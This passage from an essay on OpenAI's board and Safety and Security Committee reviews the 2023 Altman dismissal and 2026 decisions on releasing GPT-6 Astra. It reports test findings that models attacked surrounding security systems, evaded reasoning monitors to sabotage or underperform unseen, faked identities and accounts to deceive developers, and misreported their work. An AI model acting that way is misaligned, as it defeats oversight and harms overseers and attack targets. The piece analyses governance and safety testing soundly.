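Roughly 700 employees demanded Altman's return, and Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, moved to hire him. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal came during a tender offer in which they could sell their shares. McCauley testified that the directors reversed their decision after staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the previous arrangement. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board at first, and most of the directors who had removed him left it.

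Loyalty to Altman doesn't fully explain the pressure, because someone who shared the directors' complaints could still prefer his return to the company's collapse. Murati agreed in her deposition that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other. The directors had also just made her interim chief executive, yet she criticised their decision because she believed OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to trial evidence that Fortune (2026) describes.

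The board's votes were enough to carry out the dismissal but not to keep it in place, because the staff and Microsoft could rebuild much of the company elsewhere and the directors could not run it without them.

Staff would not necessarily overturn every decision a board makes. Employees who threaten to resign over the loss of a chief executive may not do so over a two-month delay to a model, and some might welcome the delay. But the episode weakens the directors' position in smaller disputes, because a chief executive who ignores a board's objection to a release has less to fear if everyone knows that dismissal failed the last time. McCauley argued in court that these failures were a reason for stronger government regulation of advanced AI.

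### Astra and the Safety and Security Committee

Because the committee can halt a release, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a milder option than dismissing the chief executive. The committee had plenty of occasions to use that power in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and a forthcoming model, Astra, was proving unusually good at finding security flaws.

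| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work that lacked stronger security |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run after tightening its security requirements |
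| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. The company's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. Such a rule can stop a project without a majority vote, but someone still has to decide that the model has reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded the night before that test results and expert assessments no longer let it rule out the Critical level.

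OpenAI also gave its staff a way to stop work without a vote. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity rather than continue until a committee votes to halt it.

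#### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

The case for releasing Astra relied largely on OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this 56% of the time when tested without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra "our most aligned model to date".

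OpenAI also published unfavourable findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected. Outsiders also had some access before the launch, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private tester.

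Less than four weeks after the release, the institute published much less reassuring results. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The head of the institute's testing team still found the behaviour concerning, because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

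OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, so both sets of results may be accurate. But anyone deciding on September 3 mainly from OpenAI's results would have seen a more favourable picture than someone who waited until the end of the month. Nobody outside the company knows which results the committee saw, or when.

#### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own safety standards. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and reporting accurately on its work. The model was also more deceptive in testing than the version already on sale, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

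The decision to cancel came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety, which makes that explanation less plausible. The cancellation was less final than a veto might be, because OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it. A revised version could therefore come up for approval under another name.

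Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thinks OpenAI was right to make it but should not have been the one to decide. Neither Jackson nor Stanciuc mentions the committee, nor do OpenAI's four statements on Astra between August 7 and September 3.

At least three explanations fit this record. The committee may have pressed for the delays and the cancellation in private. It may have said nothing, while managers held back a model because they expected the committee to reject it. In that case the committee would have had power without casting a vote, much as the other members of a central bank's committee do when the chair proposes only what they will accept. Or managers may have decided alone and would have done the same if the committee had not existed.

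The third explanation is easy to believe for the cancellation, since the committee cannot overrule management's refusal to release a model. The release of GPT-6 Astra is more informative because the committee could have changed the result. Either it agreed that the safeguards were sufficient, it lacked the votes to object, or nobody asked it.

#### What its members have said

In an interview that Fortune published in November 2025, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said its remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems, not only existential dangers. If so, the committee could have taken up both the cyberattack risk and GPT-6.1's dishonesty. But Kolter declined to say whether it had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality, according to *Who Is Zico Kolter*.

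Paul Christiano published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on September 9, six days after Astra's release. Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. These figures cover the whole field and can't be compared directly with the risk of one release, but they suggest that the committee gained a member with a low tolerance for risk. Whether that changed any result depends on the other members' views and on the unpublished quota.

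Christiano reports being encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members take these issues, but also asks the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because OpenAI has not published a vote, a dissent or a list of the releases the committee has considered. OpenAI has confirmed only that the committee reviewed a safety assessment in 2024.

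### Successes that nobody reports

Disputes expose a board's failures much more often than its successes. Suppose a board handles 30 releases, 27 of them well and three badly. If leaks and lawsuits expose two failures and only one success, two thirds of the publicly known cases will be failures, although the board failed only a tenth of the time. Most reviews by Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board left no public trace. They may have been careful or a formality.

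The absence of a known veto is equally hard to interpret. A committee that would block one release in ten has a 35% chance of approving ten in a row. That chance is higher if managers withdraw the worst models before the committee sees them.

The record is also too narrow to test most voting theory. The 2023 dismissal is the only episode with a publicly known vote split, and that vote concerned a chief executive rather than a model. The other episodes can't show whether a different quota would have stopped a dangerous release, because no tally is public and in some of them nobody voted. They also can't show how a board of competing developers and public representatives would behave, because almost all of them took place inside one company under one chief executive.

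Even the successes on record came to light by accident. Murati sent a model for review, the kind of routine check a safety board needs, but this became public in 2026 only because Musk had sued.
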